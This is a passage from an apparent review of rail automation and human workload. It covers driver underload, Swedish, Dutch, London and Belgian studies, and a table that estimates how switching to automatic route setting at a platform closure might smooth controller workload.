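The Swedish analysis by Europe's Rail predicts the opposite problem for drivers. Researchers listed the tasks of drivers on the Iron Ore Line in northern Sweden, partly by observing them, and used earlier studies to work out how each task would change.

The researchers inferred risks of lost skills and slower reactions to faults, as well as underload, fatigue and boredom. They did not measure any of these on the railway, and they recommend checking the analysis with experts or field observations. Their predictions are plausible, but they are largely findings from other studies applied to Swedish trains.

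Brandenburger and colleagues measured workload in a separate simulator study, in which 29 professional train drivers either controlled their speed by hand or supervised software that did it on the sections of track equipped for it. Workload was lower with the software and considerably below the drivers' own optimum. On the same questionnaire, traffic controllers with automatic route setting had reported workload close to their own optimum. Routine supervision may therefore be more likely to leave a driver with too little to do than a controller, who has many trains to watch.

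The Dutch ratings neither confirm nor refute this. Only three drivers rated the delay scenario with automated trains, and all gave it a 3. A few drivers found the simulator more demanding than a real train because it lacked trackside signs. In discussions afterwards, though, drivers named lower workload, boredom and reduced attention as risks of automatic operation.

Giving some of the driving back to the driver could relieve underload in the cab, but it would also affect the control room. The Dutch simulation compared traffic with no automated trains to traffic with only automated trains. If automation levels changed during a journey, controllers would have a mix of trains that follow the planned times to the second and trains whose drivers interpret those times. They would need to know which kind each train was and when that changed.

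### What fixed levels suggest about changing ones

None of these rail studies tested automation that changes its level by itself. The experiments in London, Berlin and the Netherlands kept the controllers' automation, or that of the trains, at one level throughout each session, and the Belgian records come from controllers who chose how much automation to use. Related tools do not adjust a controller's automation during a shift either. The Belgian comfort-zone model in *Workload Dynamics in Safety-Critical Monitoring Roles* estimates errors, the Infrabel predictor forecasts workload, and the dispatch simulator SHADO, developed for the Federal Railroad Administration, compares staffing and technology.

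No field trial of adaptive automation in rail traffic control seems to have been published either, although a railway or supplier could have run one without reporting it. The 2025 review *Charting the landscape of rail human factors and automation* found that studies of rail automation focus mainly on drivers, use small samples and pay little attention to communication between operators.

There is clear interest in adjusting automation levels. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Automation Myth #3* (2022) argues that automation must work more intelligently with operators, as part of the same team, to avoid overload and underload. The agency (2023) also describes the first signs of teamwork between controllers and automation. Europe's Rail's *Autonomous Route Setting AnRS conceptual studies* (2025) looks ahead to more autonomous route setting, but its title indicates that the work is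 still conceptual.

The last row of the table uses the London ratings to roughly estimate what changing the automation level might achieve. It assumes that a controller works with auto-routes until the platform closes and then gets automatic route setting. No controller worked this way, so the row combines ratings from the two separate sessions.

| Arrangement | Before the closure | After the closure | Increase |
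|---|---|---|---|
| Manual throughout | 4.40 | 5.52 | 1.12 |
| Auto-routes throughout | 3.31 | 4.37 | 1.06 |
| Automatic route setting throughout | 1.77 | 3.69 | 1.92 |
| Auto-routes, then automatic route setting | 3.31 | 3.69 | 0.38 |

Turning the software on only when the platform closes would keep the controller busier in normal running and nearly eliminate the jump in workload at the closure. After the closure, the controller would be as well off as if the software had been running all along. This is the strongest argument for adaptive automation in the rail evidence.

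The estimate assumes that a controller's workload after the closure does not depend on what they were doing before it. The workload could be lower than estimated, because a controller who has routed some of the trains may know the situation better, or higher, because they would have to adjust to a new division of work just as the disruption began. Changing in the other direction also adds work. Workload ratings with auto-routes were higher at the start of the session, while controllers set the routes up, and fell soon afterwards. A system that returned work on a quiet night would have to allow for this setup work, or set up the auto-routes itself.

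The estimate also leaves out the quality of the software's decisions. Adaptive automation normally gives the software more to do when the operator is busiest, but automatic route setting is least reliable during disruptions. A system trained to imitate Belgian controllers would raise the automation level on calm nights and lower it during disruptions, which would worsen both underload and overload.

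Raising the automation level only where trains can still follow the timetable would avoid much of this conflict. After the platform closed in London, automatic route setting kept routing trains in the unaffected parts of the area, and controllers intervened significantly less than when they routed every train by hand. An adaptive system that took over only those parts would have to identify them correctly and update their boundary as delays spread, because a train that runs normally at 8:05 may need the replacement platform at 8:15.
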